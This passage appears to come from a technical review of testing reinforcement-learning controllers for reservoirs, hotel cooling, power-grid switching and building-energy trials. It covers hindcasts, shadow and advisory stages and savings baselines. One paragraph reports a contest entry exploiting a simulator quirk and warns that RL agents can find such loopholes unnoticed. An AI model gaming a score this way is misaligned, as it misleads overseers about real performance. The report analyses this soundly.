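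The Québec study is the most recent, and it did hold out later years. Villeneuve, Séguin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing short-term hydropower production with a multi-agent reinforcement learning model*, trained two agents, one for each of two neighbouring dams that supply power to the aluminium company Rio Tinto. Every hour for 96 hours, each agent chooses how much water to send through its turbines. The team trained them on data from 2010 to 2020 and compared them with the operators' real decisions in eight cases from 2020 and 2021. (The paper's conclusion gives the training period as 2010 to 2022, which would overlap with the tests.)

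The agents produced 3.34% more energy than the operators on average. The reward has no term for energy and favours steady releases and reservoir levels close to the starting and target volumes, so the gain probably comes from the available actions, most of which are releases at which the turbines run efficiently. The agents also had to finish only near the target volume, and the energy that any missing water could have produced would have to be subtracted before the figures were comparable. A conventional optimizer did better overall, although the agents beat it in the September 2020 case. Villeneuve and colleagues suggest that RL may perform better under the high inflows of 2020, but one case is very little evidence for this.

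The largest gap is spring, since the team removed March to June because snowmelt makes those months so different that they biased the training. This is reasonable for a controller meant for the rest of the year, but it leaves out the regime shift that would test the controller hardest. An operator would need another method for those four months and a rule for when to switch.

Villeneuve and colleagues also summarize two other hydropower studies. In Ecuador, Campo Carrera and Udias (2025) used RL to run connected plants hour by hour, with promising results compared with past operation. They evaluated it on a system model learned from data, which may be unreliable in conditions missing from those data. In the other study, a conventional optimizer beat three RL methods on two reservoirs, but one of the RL methods scaled better to a simulated system of six.

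Weak baselines are a problem in benchmarks too. In *Gym4ReaL*'s dam simulation, a standard RL method avoided overflows much better than four simple rules, but one of those rules chose releases at random and two never varied the release.

### Lake Mendocino's path to a new manual

The fullest official test of a new reservoir policy took place at Lake Mendocino. The policy, forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO), lets operators use forecasts to decide whether to keep or release water. Engineers wrote the rules and people still make the decisions, so it isn't a learned controller. Reinforcement learning could produce such a policy, but FIRO doesn't require it.

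The most ambitious version uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of likely inflows over the next 15 days. The program first calculates storage under each forecast with no release. For each day ahead, it then compares the share of forecasts that put the lake above 111,000 acre-feet with a permitted risk. For example, if the permitted risk on day five is 10% and eight of 50 forecasts put the lake above the limit by then, the program finds a release that reduces the number to five.

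Jasperse and colleagues ran this policy and three others through the inflows from January 1985 to September 2017 and through the eight enlarged storms. The table compares the four policies with the old rule curve.

| Policy | How it works | Median storage on 10 May | Spill in a 1-in-100-year event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | No rule curve, only the risk limit | +27% | −61% |
| Hybrid | The same, but with at most 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter | +15% | −79% |
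| Modified hybrid | Hybrid, with refilling from 15 February | +20% | −80% |
| Five-day | Picks one of three rule curves from a single five-day forecast | +18% | −61% |

All four policies improved both water supply and flood control at the lake, partly because they could release water before a storm. Expected flood damage along the river fell by about 2% at most, and it rose slightly between the towns of Hopland and Cloverdale. The lake collects runoff from only 7% of the river's basin, so no policy at this dam could prevent most of the damage. The team also replayed two large storms that came close together in the winter of 2005–06 to check whether the policies could make room for the second in time, and the results were consistent with the other results.

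The steering committee of federal, state, local and academic members preferred the modified hybrid. The full ensemble policy stored more water but cut hydropower by 13%, while the other three raised it by about 4%.

Although the hindcasts were good, the Corps first granted only temporary permissions, called major deviations, to depart from the manual. The committee applied on 1 November 2017 and received approval exactly a year later, too late for the winter it was meant to cover. The permission let operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet above the winter curve, but the Corps still decided on releases from that space.

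These winters were a real test because they came after the hindcast record ended. Operators held extra water for much of the wet winter of 2018–19, lowered the lake ahead of storms in January and February, and in mid-March had nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than the old rules would have left. Higher releases then brought the lake back to the old curve by early April, so no extra water remained at the end of the winter. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that FIRO increased storage in both trial years, but in 2018–19 the increase was temporary.

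The next winter was the third driest in 127 years, and no rain fell in February. The lake ended the winter with over 11,000 acre-feet more than it would have held under the old rules, a gain of 19%. Nearly half of the extra water came through the Eel River tunnel, and the old manual would have made the Corps release it. FIRO should help most when the second half of winter is dry, so two winters are too few to estimate a typical gain.

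The trials also revealed unwritten preferences. Keeping the lake above 750 feet in spring blocks access to a campground, which affects local businesses. Operators also considered any flow over the emergency spillway a failure, although the dam's designers expected it in floods rarer than about one in 50 years. A policy trained on the design documents would have treated such a spill as acceptable.

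Refilling from 15 February had been the most effective way to store more water in tests. But after the missed forecast of February 2019, the Corps' local district was reluctant to allow it, and the 2019–20 permission did not include it.

According to Talbot and Yeates's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (2026), the Corps approved a revised manual on 8 October 2025, its first to include FIRO formally. The manual lets the Corps store the same extra 11,650 acre-feet at its discretion. Under the draft assessment described in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), the Corps would use single five-day forecasts to decide whether to store extra water, rather than the 15-day ensembles that the committee preferred. Sonoma Water still runs the ensemble tool daily and uses it to recommend releases to the Corps. The hindcasts applied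 each policy strictly, so they can't show exactly how a manual that relies on discretion will perform.

*Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a status page from CW3E, the Scripps research centre that co-led the project, credits FIRO with about 54,500 acre-feet of additional water at Lake Mendocino from 2017 to March 2026. It also reports that water carried over from earlier years helped keep the lake from going dry in 2021 and 2022. Both benefits are estimates relative to the old rules.

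*Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (The Mendocino Voice, 2026) reports that the lake was more than 7 feet lower in November 2026 than a year earlier. The old rules might have left the lake even lower, so the drop doesn't show that the new manual failed. Checking would require running the old rules on the same year's inflow.

Other dams are at earlier stages. Nearby Lake Sonoma operates under a temporary permission, and Sonoma Water hopes for a new manual by 2030. A 2024 law requires the Corps to include FIRO, as far as practicable, whenever it updates a manual.

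### When the climate changes

A hindcast shows how a policy would have handled past river flows, so it is weaker evidence if future storms and droughts are different. Jasperse and colleagues expect climate change to make the region's weather more variable and extreme. To check how the policy handles such changes, testers can run it on enlarged storms and altered synthetic flows, but they have to choose how large to make the alterations.

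A simple first test of a learned reservoir policy is to train it without the wettest and driest years on record, then test it on those years, though this doesn't reproduce a future climate.

Another response is to rely more on forecasts and less on the calendar. If the rainy season starts later, a fixed curve still empties the lake on 1 November, whereas a forecast-based policy can wait. But the forecasts must be accurate far enough ahead. According to Talbot and Yeates, Lake Mendocino needs three to five days of warning, because it takes two days to release the extra water and one to three more for it to flow past the flood-prone town of Guerneville. Forecasts of heavy rain are best in the western United States and worse in the central and southeastern states, where thunderstorms and tropical weather matter more. Lake Mendocino's results are therefore weak evidence that a forecast-based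 policy would work at a dam in Georgia, and they would become weaker evidence for Lake Mendocino itself if its storms became harder to predict.

Some researchers build caution into the policy. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calculates hydropower policies for four inflow regimes, from low to high. The more risk-averse policies burn more fuel and keep more water in the reservoir. This protects against shortages but raises the flood risk, so the operator has to specify which risk to avoid. In the wet months of the highest-inflow regime, small changes in date or storage could make the policy release very different amounts of water. Operators would probably find such a policy hard to trust.

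The timing of storms can change as well as their size, and both matter. *Dam Management in the Era of Climate Change* (2025) models rainfall in which one storm makes another more likely. The best policy in this model releases water at the maximum rate once the lake passes a threshold, which falls as rainfall intensifies. A hindcast with few back-to-back storms could therefore favour a policy that keeps the lake too full between storms.

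The remaining option is to revise the policy more often. Lake Mendocino's flood rules went 66 years without a major change. Jasperse and colleagues propose letting operators use forecasts more freely once measured forecast skill improves enough. By the same measure, the Corps could keep less extra water in the lake if the forecasts got worse.

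## Running beside the operators before taking control

Replaying records can't show how a controller handles late readings, a broken meter or a fan that is sometimes off but was always on in the training data. Shadow operation exposes the controller to these problems without letting it operate the equipment. In advisory operation, staff also see each proposal and may carry it out.

### What the two stages can show

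In shadow mode, engineers can check whether a controller responds in time, keeps its proposals within the limits and receives the data it was designed to use. They can also examine where its proposals differ most from the existing controller's outputs. But they can't learn from the log what would have happened if the plant had followed the proposals.

Shadow operation doesn't show what would happen over time if a learned controller were in charge, because the old controller still runs the equipment and each new proposal starts from the conditions the old controller created. Suppose that closing a cooling valve by 10 percentage points leaves a room 0.1°C warmer after five minutes. If the learned controller kept the valve 10 points lower, the room might warm by about 1°C in an hour, or the controller might respond to the warmth by opening the valve again.

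Advisory operation produces outcomes only for advice that operators follow. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, operators accept 60, and 55 of those work well. The 40 they rejected may have come on the most unusual days, so the 55 successes are weak evidence of how those 40 would have turned out. And if the operators would have made 50 of the 60 changes anyway, the tool influenced only ten decisions. Having operators write down their own plan before they see the advice would show how often the two agree, but it adds some work.

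### The hotel study

Ali and colleagues describe shadow operation in unusual detail. Their system runs three learned programs on a small computer in each hotel. One forecasts temperatures five minutes ahead, another proposes how far to open each cooling valve, and the third estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under its conventional controls.

The forecaster has the best seasonal evidence. The team ran it on 18 months of records from the first hotel, including every change of season, and its average error was between 0.16 and 0.45°C, depending on the type of unit. It adjusts itself after every reading, so it didn't need retraining. This is a good result, but temperatures usually change little in five minutes. An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the valve controller makes good decisions.

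The valve controller has run in shadow mode on 104 units at the first hotel since 19 September 2026. It responds in under 0.2 seconds, and the team found no valve command that came from it.

#### A reward that favoured a closed valve

The controller's reward adds a comfort term and an energy term, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in the version now in shadow, and subtracts small penalties for moving the valve and for holding it open. The comfort term is zero within 0.5°C of the target temperature and falls to −1 at 2°C away. The energy term is

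−α(E − T) when energy use E is at or above a target T

+β(T − E) when it is below the target

where α and β set how strongly the reward responds. A positive β looks like a sensible bonus for saving energy. But suppose β is 1 and closing the valve puts energy use 1 unit below the target. The bonus is then worth 0.6, while the worst possible comfort penalty costs only 0.4. A closed valve scores +0.2 however hot the room gets, and a comfortable room that exactly meets the energy target scores about zero. The team therefore set β to zero, which brings the closed valve's score down to −0.4. For fan-coil units, which cool individual rooms, it left out the energy term.

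Another weakness of the comfort term is that it never falls below −1, so a room 5°C too warm scores no worse than one 2°C too warm. In one simulated training run, units spent 11 to 51% of their time more than 2°C from the target, where a small improvement in temperature did not raise the comfort score.

#### A safety layer with nothing to learn

Every proposal passes through rules that training can't change. The first limits each valve to a move of 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. The second holds the valve still for three cycles and ignores changes smaller than 2 points. The third sets whether the controller is in shadow or active, and a separate register must list a unit as live before any command can reach its valve.

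These rules prevent sudden movements, but the controller can still close a valve gradually. Closing a fully open valve takes at least ten cycles, or about 50 minutes, and a room could overheat after that.

The 10-point limit can also make a policy look more cautious in shadow than it would be in control. The software measures each move from the last command the valve carried out, which in shadow came from the building's own controller. Once limited, a proposal therefore can't differ from that command by more than 10 points, even if the policy's raw output would close the valve. The limit has rarely taken effect so far, but a shadow log should also include the raw output.

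#### The simulator that got cause and effect wrong

The first version of the controller trained in a simulator built from the hotels' records. To predict what a unit would do next, the simulator looked up the seven most similar past moments. For some units, this produced the link between open valves and hot rooms described earlier. For most, moving the valve had no effect on the simulated temperature.

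The simulator's energy predictions were wrong too. Valve opening and energy use rose together in the raw data, but in the simulator they moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units. One controller trained for 600,000 steps without improving because the simulated building didn't respond to its actions.

The team added physical rules that corrected the direction and cut the six-hour energy error to about a sixth. But each remedy that worked also kept the policy close to the recorded data, where a simulator isn't needed. The team then dropped the simulator. The simulator's problems also undermine an earlier result for one unit, in which comfort violations fell from 57.4% to 42.3% of the time while energy use fell by about 10%. The team ran that comparison in the simulator and doesn't present it as evidence about the hotel.

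In the second version, a penalty keeps each night's new policy close to the one already in place. In a replay of 60 days, a version without this penalty and other corrections drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the building's usual valve positions. The software tests each night's candidate policy on records from Sundays held out of training. This guards against memorizing the training records, but it doesn't test the policy in a new season.

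#### Five levels of evidence

The team separates its evidence into five levels.

| Evidence | What the team compares | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Two controllers from the same simulated starting points | How they behave in the simulator |
| Offline measures | The policy's choices with held-out records | How far the policy departs from past practice |
| Shadow | Live proposals with what the building did | Whether the proposals are timely and plausible |
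| Active pilot | Results with the controller in charge | Comfort and energy outcomes |
| Certified savings | Metered energy with a baseline | How much energy the controller saved |

One offline measure is the typical difference between the policy's valve position and the building's. Another is how often, when the two differ by at least 5 points, the policy differs in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further in a hot room. A policy can do well on both measures and still use too much energy.

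Shadow operation has already revealed problems that did not appear in the records. The fans in the fan-coil units were off in 23% of live cycles, but the exported records showed them as always on. The policy also tended to switch between extremes on a type of fan-coil unit it had not been trained on. The team can't yet calculate an energy result, even for the shadow period, because an energy meter needs repair.

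#### The energy baseline that failed its bias test

The baseline comes from the second hotel, not the one with 104 units. It predicts daily energy use mainly from outdoor heat and humidity, using only data from days when the conventional controller was in use.

The baseline model passed its tests for accuracy and day-to-day error on 43 held-out validation days, but its bias was +7.85%, above the 5% limit. The team attributes the bias to a regime shift. In December 2025, the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same peak outdoor heat and humidity. The team still selected the model for deployment, partly because it is easy to interpret.

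An error of this size could hide most of a real saving. Suppose the conventional controller would have used 100 units of energy, but an outdated baseline predicts only 92. A new controller that uses 90 has saved 10% but appears to have saved about 2%. If the hotel's energy use had shifted the other way, a controller that saved nothing could have appeared to save energy.

The same baseline did much better on another 46-day period, when its predicted total was within 0.07% of the meter because errors on individual days cancelled out. Training on a longer history also cut the error in total energy from 6.05% to 1.38% on the same test period. The method may still be useful despite the failed test, but one accurate total doesn't show that it will stay accurate after the next change in the hotel.

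Ali and colleagues say they haven't shown any improvement in comfort or energy use in a real building. Their evidence supports only the claim that the learned controller is ready for an active pilot, in which it would alternate days with the conventional controller. The baseline covers one hotel for less than two full years, and the shadow results cover less than one full year. The controller also doesn't use the forecasts yet.

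### When to move up a stage, and when to go back

The hotel software can promote a unit from shadow to active after only five hours if it predicts a violation rate below 40%. An operator can also promote the unit. No command reaches the valve unless the unit is listed as live. The software returns an active unit to shadow if the measured violation rate reaches 60%. The gap between 40% and 60% prevents a unit from switching back and forth whenever its rate changes slightly.

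Five hours can't cover even one day's weather, so this rule is only suitable as a basic check. The promotion figure is also a prediction, because nobody has carried out the actions yet, whereas the demotion figure is measured. A fixed 60% threshold could demote a good controller during a heat wave even if the old one would have done worse. The nightly learner has stricter criteria, including four error-free weeks in which its typical distance from the existing policy stays within 5 points, but four weeks still fall within one season.

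An operator could use criteria like these instead:

| Step | Evidence needed | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow to advice | Proposals arrive on time and within limits in each regime where staff will see them, and engineers can explain the largest disagreements | A sensor fails, or equipment enters a state absent from the training data |
| Advice to limited control | Results are no worse than on comparable days without advice, staff reject known bad proposals, and someone has rehearsed the return to the old controller | Staff keep refusing advice for the same reason |
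| Limited to wider control | A live trial shows acceptable results in the worst regime, not just on average | Results fall below the baseline, a new regime begins, or an operator asks for the old controller back |

It makes sense to give a controller authority regime by regime rather than once and for all. A controller with a good record in autumn could keep control in autumn and go back to advising the operators in its first heat wave. In the Chinese server rooms, the policy controlled four cooling units at first and later all of them. Operators could extend a controller's authority by outdoor temperature in the same way.

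### Two ways to relieve a power line

Grid operators have more reason than hotels to keep people in charge, because one bad action can start a blackout. Much of the research concerns overloaded lines. Electricity divides among all the paths between generators and consumers, so one line can overload while neighbouring lines have spare capacity.

Redispatch relieves the line by changing where the electricity comes from. The operator pays one power station to produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. This works well but is expensive. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026).

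Topology switching changes the route power takes through the grid. Many substations have two busbars, which are metal bars that lines, generators and consumers connect to. When the switch between the bars is closed, the substation acts as a single junction. Opening the switch splits it into two and sends power along different lines. Switching costs almost nothing, but the split leaves fewer alternative routes if a line fails, and operators have to be able to lose any single component without a blackout.

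There are also many possible actions. In *RL2Grid*'s example, a small substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 55 possible switching actions. A single substation in its larger grids can have more than 65,000. Some actions work only in combination. On one of the two European grids that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, their method found no single change that helped, but two substation splits together reduced the total overload from 1,269 to 163 megawatts. An operator who accepts only half of such a plan could make the overload worse.

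### Contests and benchmarks

RTE, the French grid operator, organizes simulation contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Each entry controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps, and the goal is to keep the grid running through changing demand, maintenance and sudden line failures. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes environments with five to 118 substations.

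A learned agent from the Austrian company enliteAI won the 2022 contest. In simulation it had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for redispatch alone, and reduced redispatch costs by 60%. In the 2026 contest, one of the top five entries had no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes this entry, which generated possible actions with optimization, simulated each one ten minutes ahead, and completed 189 of 208 test weeks. The team had also tried learned components in three places: one made no detectable difference, another only matched the handwritten rule, and a policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. These results cover only the models the team tried and don't show that learning can't help.

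The entry also exploited a quirk in the contest's simulated attacker, which cancels an attack on a region if any of its possible targets there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one of these target lines disconnected in each region. Over 764 practice weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, an attacker could choose another line, and the disconnected lines would be unavailable as backup. Here engineers found the loophole and reported it, but an RL agent could find a similar one by trial and error, and people might not notice it from the score.

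RL2Grid tests standard RL methods on 39 tasks. Survival is the share of a simulated month that passes before the grid fails. The table shows the best results among the methods tested on the switching tasks.

| Simulated grid | Plain RL | RL with simple operating rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with maintenance and line failures | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
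| 118 substations, with maintenance, line failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

One of the simple rules keeps the controller idle while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Another gradually returns the grid to its normal layout. Even with these rules, the best result on the larger grids was equivalent to about nine days. The benchmark used basic methods and limited training to 48 hours, so this result is a poor guide to what the best agents can do. By comparison, the 2026 contest entry failed in 9% of its test weeks.

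The benchmark is also easier than a real grid in some ways. Its data are synthetic, its network is smaller than real ones, which can have thousands of nodes, and it disconnects lines at random instead of checking that the grid could survive the loss of any one of them. A high score wouldn't be enough to justify live control, although a low one is a good reason to wait.

### Planning tomorrow and advising today

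Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, adapted enliteAI's winning agent to advise operators. In the first use, the agent plans the next day from a forecast. The operator sets a preference between 0 (redispatch only) and 1 (switching only).

The test covered about 245 congested days from a simulated 2050, with all 52 weeks represented. Redispatch alone left 0.68% of the original congestion, and switching alone left 5.20%. With the preference set to 0.5, the mixed plan left 0.39% and used about a fifth of the redispatch and 57% of the switching. Mixing the two methods worked better than using either alone, at least when the forecast was right.

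In a separate test, the team wrote switching plans for one forecast, then ran them with wind output 10% higher or lower everywhere, or 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other. More than three-quarters of the plans still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a few made it far worse, with what the team calls "potentially disastrous overflows". The plans could not fall back on redispatch, so the test was harsher than normal operation.

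In the second use, the agent monitors the grid in real time. When it predicts an overload, it searches for actions and shows the operator a ranked list with the simulated effect of each. The operator can test an option, confirm it or ignore the list. Suggestions arrive in under three seconds, so the operator has nearly all the available time to check them. Fuxjäger and colleagues built a prototype on a simulated grid and did not run a live trial.

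### What grid operators have tried

Grid Mind, the voltage adviser in Jiangsu, learned its policy from data, whereas the best-documented switching tools at European grid operators search through possible actions and test them with a model of the grid. The record of the European tools is therefore useful for learning how staff handle advice, but not for judging learned controllers.

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has put one of these tools in its control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in an area with many new solar parks. Each evening, staff compare switching plans for the next day by expected line loading and the number of changes required. A simple plan often reduces the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

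The original idea was to calculate new plans every day, but this took too long, and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could use it safely. TenneT therefore gives operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which the developers discuss with them and update about once a month. The shortlist is easier to use but may be slow to adapt when the weather or solar output changes between updates.

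Planners at two European operators were evaluating Westerbeck and colleagues' tool in May 2026. The tool has to finish within 15 minutes because Belgian planners have less than 30 minutes to decide on their switching. It first screens options with a fast approximation, then runs a full calculation on the most promising ones. On one grid, only 16.9% of the options given the full calculation passed.

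| Project | Method | Latest known stage | Seasons covered | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TenneT's GridOptions | Search | First version in use for day-ahead planning | Not established | Not published with the first version |
| Westerbeck and colleagues' tool | Search | Under evaluation at two operators in May 2026 | Results for one moment on a past day per grid | Not published with the results |
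| AI4REALNET | Several, including RL | Integration at RTE planned for April 2026 | Not established | Not established |

AI4REALNET is a European research project whose members include RTE and TenneT. In February 2026, the project reported that it was still testing its code and would combine the parts at RTE in April (AI4REALNET, 2026). CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with ways to assess trust and workload. The project has since released its grid assistant as open-source software, according to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. These sources don't establish how the assistant performed in a control room.

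Other recent work is at a similar stage. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), written partly by TenneT staff, tests planning methods on a single congested day. A September 2026 conference session listed by LF Energy (2026) featured RL agents that respond to line failures, but on a benchmark network. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Britain's grid operator NESO, counts 13 operators with some kind of switching tool and says current tools are used only in tests or for limited control-room support. It also warns that machine learning methods are fragile when the network changes.

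These accounts give no figures on refusals, but they suggest several reasons for them. Staff may not understand a plan well enough to use it, or they may prefer a simpler one. On one grid, a plan with two disconnections left 918 megawatts of overload, and adding two substation splits reduced this only to 905. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to choose the first plan because each extra switching action adds risk. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) adds that a tool may not account for operators' preferences or expert knowledge, or may simplify the physics too much. If staff record which reason applies, developers can tell whether the tool lacked a limit or made a wrong prediction.

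### Advice that is usually right

A high acceptance rate may be a bad sign, because operators may have stopped checking the advice they accept. Suppose a grid tool gives good advice on 99% of ordinary days but on only 60% of days with unusual weather. In a year with 350 ordinary days and 15 unusual ones, it would be wrong about ten times, including six times on the unusual days. An operator who accepted everything would be right 97% of the time. Checking each plan for 15 minutes would take about 91 hours a year and catch at most ten errors, so an operator could understandably stop checking.

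Stopping can have serious consequences because some tools leave important checks to people. Westerbeck and colleagues' tool doesn't calculate short circuits or whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance. Operators have to run those studies when necessary, and the studies won't get done if staff assume that the software has covered everything.

A person in the loop is therefore a safeguard only if they have the time, information and habit needed to reject bad proposals. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing advice gradually so that operators can learn when to trust it. A control room can measure whether operators reject bad proposals by including known bad ones in simulator training and counting how many of them staff reject. Surveys of trust can't replace this test, because operators may trust the controller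 most just before its first serious mistake.

Staff can also focus full checks on unusual days. In the example above, fully checking only the 15 unusual days would take less than four hours a year and could catch six of the ten errors. The tool could require a full check whenever the day's conditions fall in a cell of the coverage table with little or no data. This won't catch a change in what the operators want, so staff should still check some ordinary days at random. Turning the advice off on scheduled days would also help staff keep their skill at planning without it.

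## Measuring a live trial in changing weather

A plant can run only one controller at a time, so nobody can measure how much energy the old controller would have used while the learned one was running. Evaluators have to estimate this baseline, and changing weather makes that hard. A learned controller that takes over a cooling plant at the end of summer will seem to save energy even if it copies the old one exactly, because cooler weather reduces the demand for cooling.

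### Four trial designs

| Design | How it works | What it controls for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate days | The controllers take turns, daily or in longer blocks | Season, ageing equipment, slow changes in use | Each controller inherits the conditions the other left behind |
| Matched periods | Engineers compare periods that had similar weather under each controller | The weather variables they matched | Anything else that changed between the periods |
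| Twin buildings | Each controller runs one of two similar buildings | Weather, hour by hour | Permanent differences between the buildings |
| Modelled baseline | A model fitted to the old controller's records predicts its energy use in the trial's weather | The variables in the model | Model error, and changes in the building |

Identical side-by-side buildings, which seem to offer the cleanest comparison of two controllers, are nearly nonexistent, according to *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025). If the buildings are only similar, one might use 4% more energy than the other under any controller, which is a large error when the saving is 10%. Swapping the controllers between buildings halfway through the trial removes most of this error.

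Alternating controllers from day to day requires only one building, and the Trane chiller trials used this method. The schedule should be set in advance, preferably at random, because staff might otherwise give the learned controller the easier days.

Alternating between controllers also introduces a bias, because buildings store heat. In an invented winter example, an office's concrete releases 100 kWh of heat for each degree it cools, and either controller would use about 200 kWh of heat a day over a month. On its day, the learned controller lets the concrete cool by 0.5°C, so it uses only 150 kWh. The next day, the old controller uses 250 kWh because it has to warm the concrete back up. Comparing the two days suggests a saving of 40%, but the real saving is close to zero. In an unbroken 30-day run, the same 50 kWh would be less than 1% of the total.

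Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that short tests show larger savings because of stored heat, an effect they expect to last a handful of days at most. In homes, the average cost saving was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. The two-hour gap after each handover in the Trane trials may be enough for a chiller plant but not for a heavy building. Two-week blocks with the first few days discarded would be safer for such a building, although they leave less data.

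### Comparing days with similar weather

A common correction for weather divides energy use by degree-days, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature is above or below a base temperature. This works if energy use is proportional to degree-days, but *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) notes that for heating and cooling equipment it usually isn't. Sorting days into weather bands makes fewer assumptions. In this invented trial, each controller ran a cooling plant for 40 days.

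| Outdoor temperature and load | Old controller | Learned controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–25°C, load below 50% | 10 days, 400 kWh a day | 20 days, 360 kWh a day | 10% |
| 15–25°C, load above 50% | 10 days, 700 kWh a day | 12 days, 630 kWh a day | 10% |
| 25–35°C, load below 50% | 8 days, 600 kWh a day | 6 days, 564 kWh a day | 6% |
| 25–35°C, load above 50% | 12 days, 1,000 kWh a day | 2 days, 960 kWh a day | 4% |

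The old controller averaged 695 kWh a day and the learned one 502, an apparent saving of 28%. But the learned controller had far more mild days. The saving would be about 7% if both had faced the old controller's mix of days, and about 9% if both had faced the learned controller's milder mix. Before seeing the results, the operator should choose weights that match the mix of days in a normal year. The bottom row covers the conditions in which the plant uses the most energy, but it includes only two days under the learned controller.

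A regression does the same job without fixed bands. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, describe a standard model of daily energy use:

E = b + h × max(0, Tₕ − T) + c × max(0, T − T꜀)

where T is the day's average outdoor temperature, b is the energy used whatever the weather, h and c are the extra energy per degree of heating and cooling, and Tₕ and T꜀ are the temperatures at which heating and cooling start. If b is 300 kWh, c is 40 kWh per degree and T꜀ is 18°C, the predicted use on a 28°C day is 300 + 40 × 10, or 700 kWh. Records from summer alone can't determine h, because the heating term is zero on every summer day.

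Other versions add sunshine and wind. None of them corrects for a change in how people use the building, which is why the hotel baseline failed its bias test.

### What 206 field tests found

In a review led from Purdue University, Khabbazi and colleagues collected 104 papers describing 206 field tests of advanced heating and cooling control, 52 in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. Most of the tests used MPC, and only 23 used RL.

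The team checked whether the baseline came from measurements, the controller ran all or most of the building, and the test lasted at least seven days. Only 29% of the papers passed, and the team thinks the protocols in the rest may give unreliable estimates. In the tests that passed, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer tests counting for more. Energy savings averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, but individual results ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%, so the averages are poor predictors for any one building.

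These savings are respectable, but there is little evidence on how they vary by season. Only 3 of the 52 residential tests and 17 of the 154 commercial ones covered both heating and cooling. Even those 17 may not all span two seasons, because some commercial buildings heat one room while cooling another on the same day. After filtering the tests, the team found no clear relationship between savings and climate or operating mode, possibly because too few comparable tests remained. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings.

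#### Simulated baselines

About a quarter of the tests compared the real performance of the new controller with a simulation of the old one. Average savings were higher in these tests than in the others, though the groups were too small for a statistical test.

Khabbazi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a building model's error is often as large as the 10–20% saving it is used to measure. As with the hotel baseline, such an error can hide a real saving as easily as exaggerate one, so random errors alone wouldn't inflate the average.

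The second reason does push estimated savings upward. Researchers adjust a model by hand and may stop when the result looks good, without meaning to bias it. A baseline model fitted to meter readings carries some of the same risk. Engineers can reduce that risk by finalizing the model before the trial and checking it on days they did not use to fit it.

#### Savings that come from next door

In commercial tests with measured baselines, energy savings averaged 27% when the controller ran part of a building and 13% when it ran all of it. The buildings also differed in other ways, but heat flow between rooms is a good reason to expect a gap.

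If a controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, and their heating has to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculated the size of this error. For one controlled zone beside one uncontrolled zone, with steady energy prices,

overestimate ÷ true saving = K₁₂ ÷ K₁₀

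where K₁₂ is the heat that flows between the zones per degree of difference, and K₁₀ is the heat that flows between the controlled zone and the outdoors. They simulated five freezing days in a small building where K₁₂ was 90 watts per degree and K₁₀ was 45, so the formula predicts an overestimate of 200%.

| Area | Cost under the old controller | Cost with advanced control in zone 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
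| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

Metering only zone 1 would show a saving of 18%, but the building as a whole saved 1.5%. For a room with no outside walls, K₁₀ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real.

The formula covers only savings from changing room temperatures, so a test in part of a building can still find a real saving from a controller that runs the equipment more efficiently at the same temperatures. Khabbazi and Kircher also give a corrected estimate that uses zone temperatures instead of an energy baseline, but it needs values for K that are hard to measure, and nobody has yet validated it in the field. None of the 46 papers in the review that covered only part of a commercial building explicitly accounted for this heat flow.

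### One office in Switzerland

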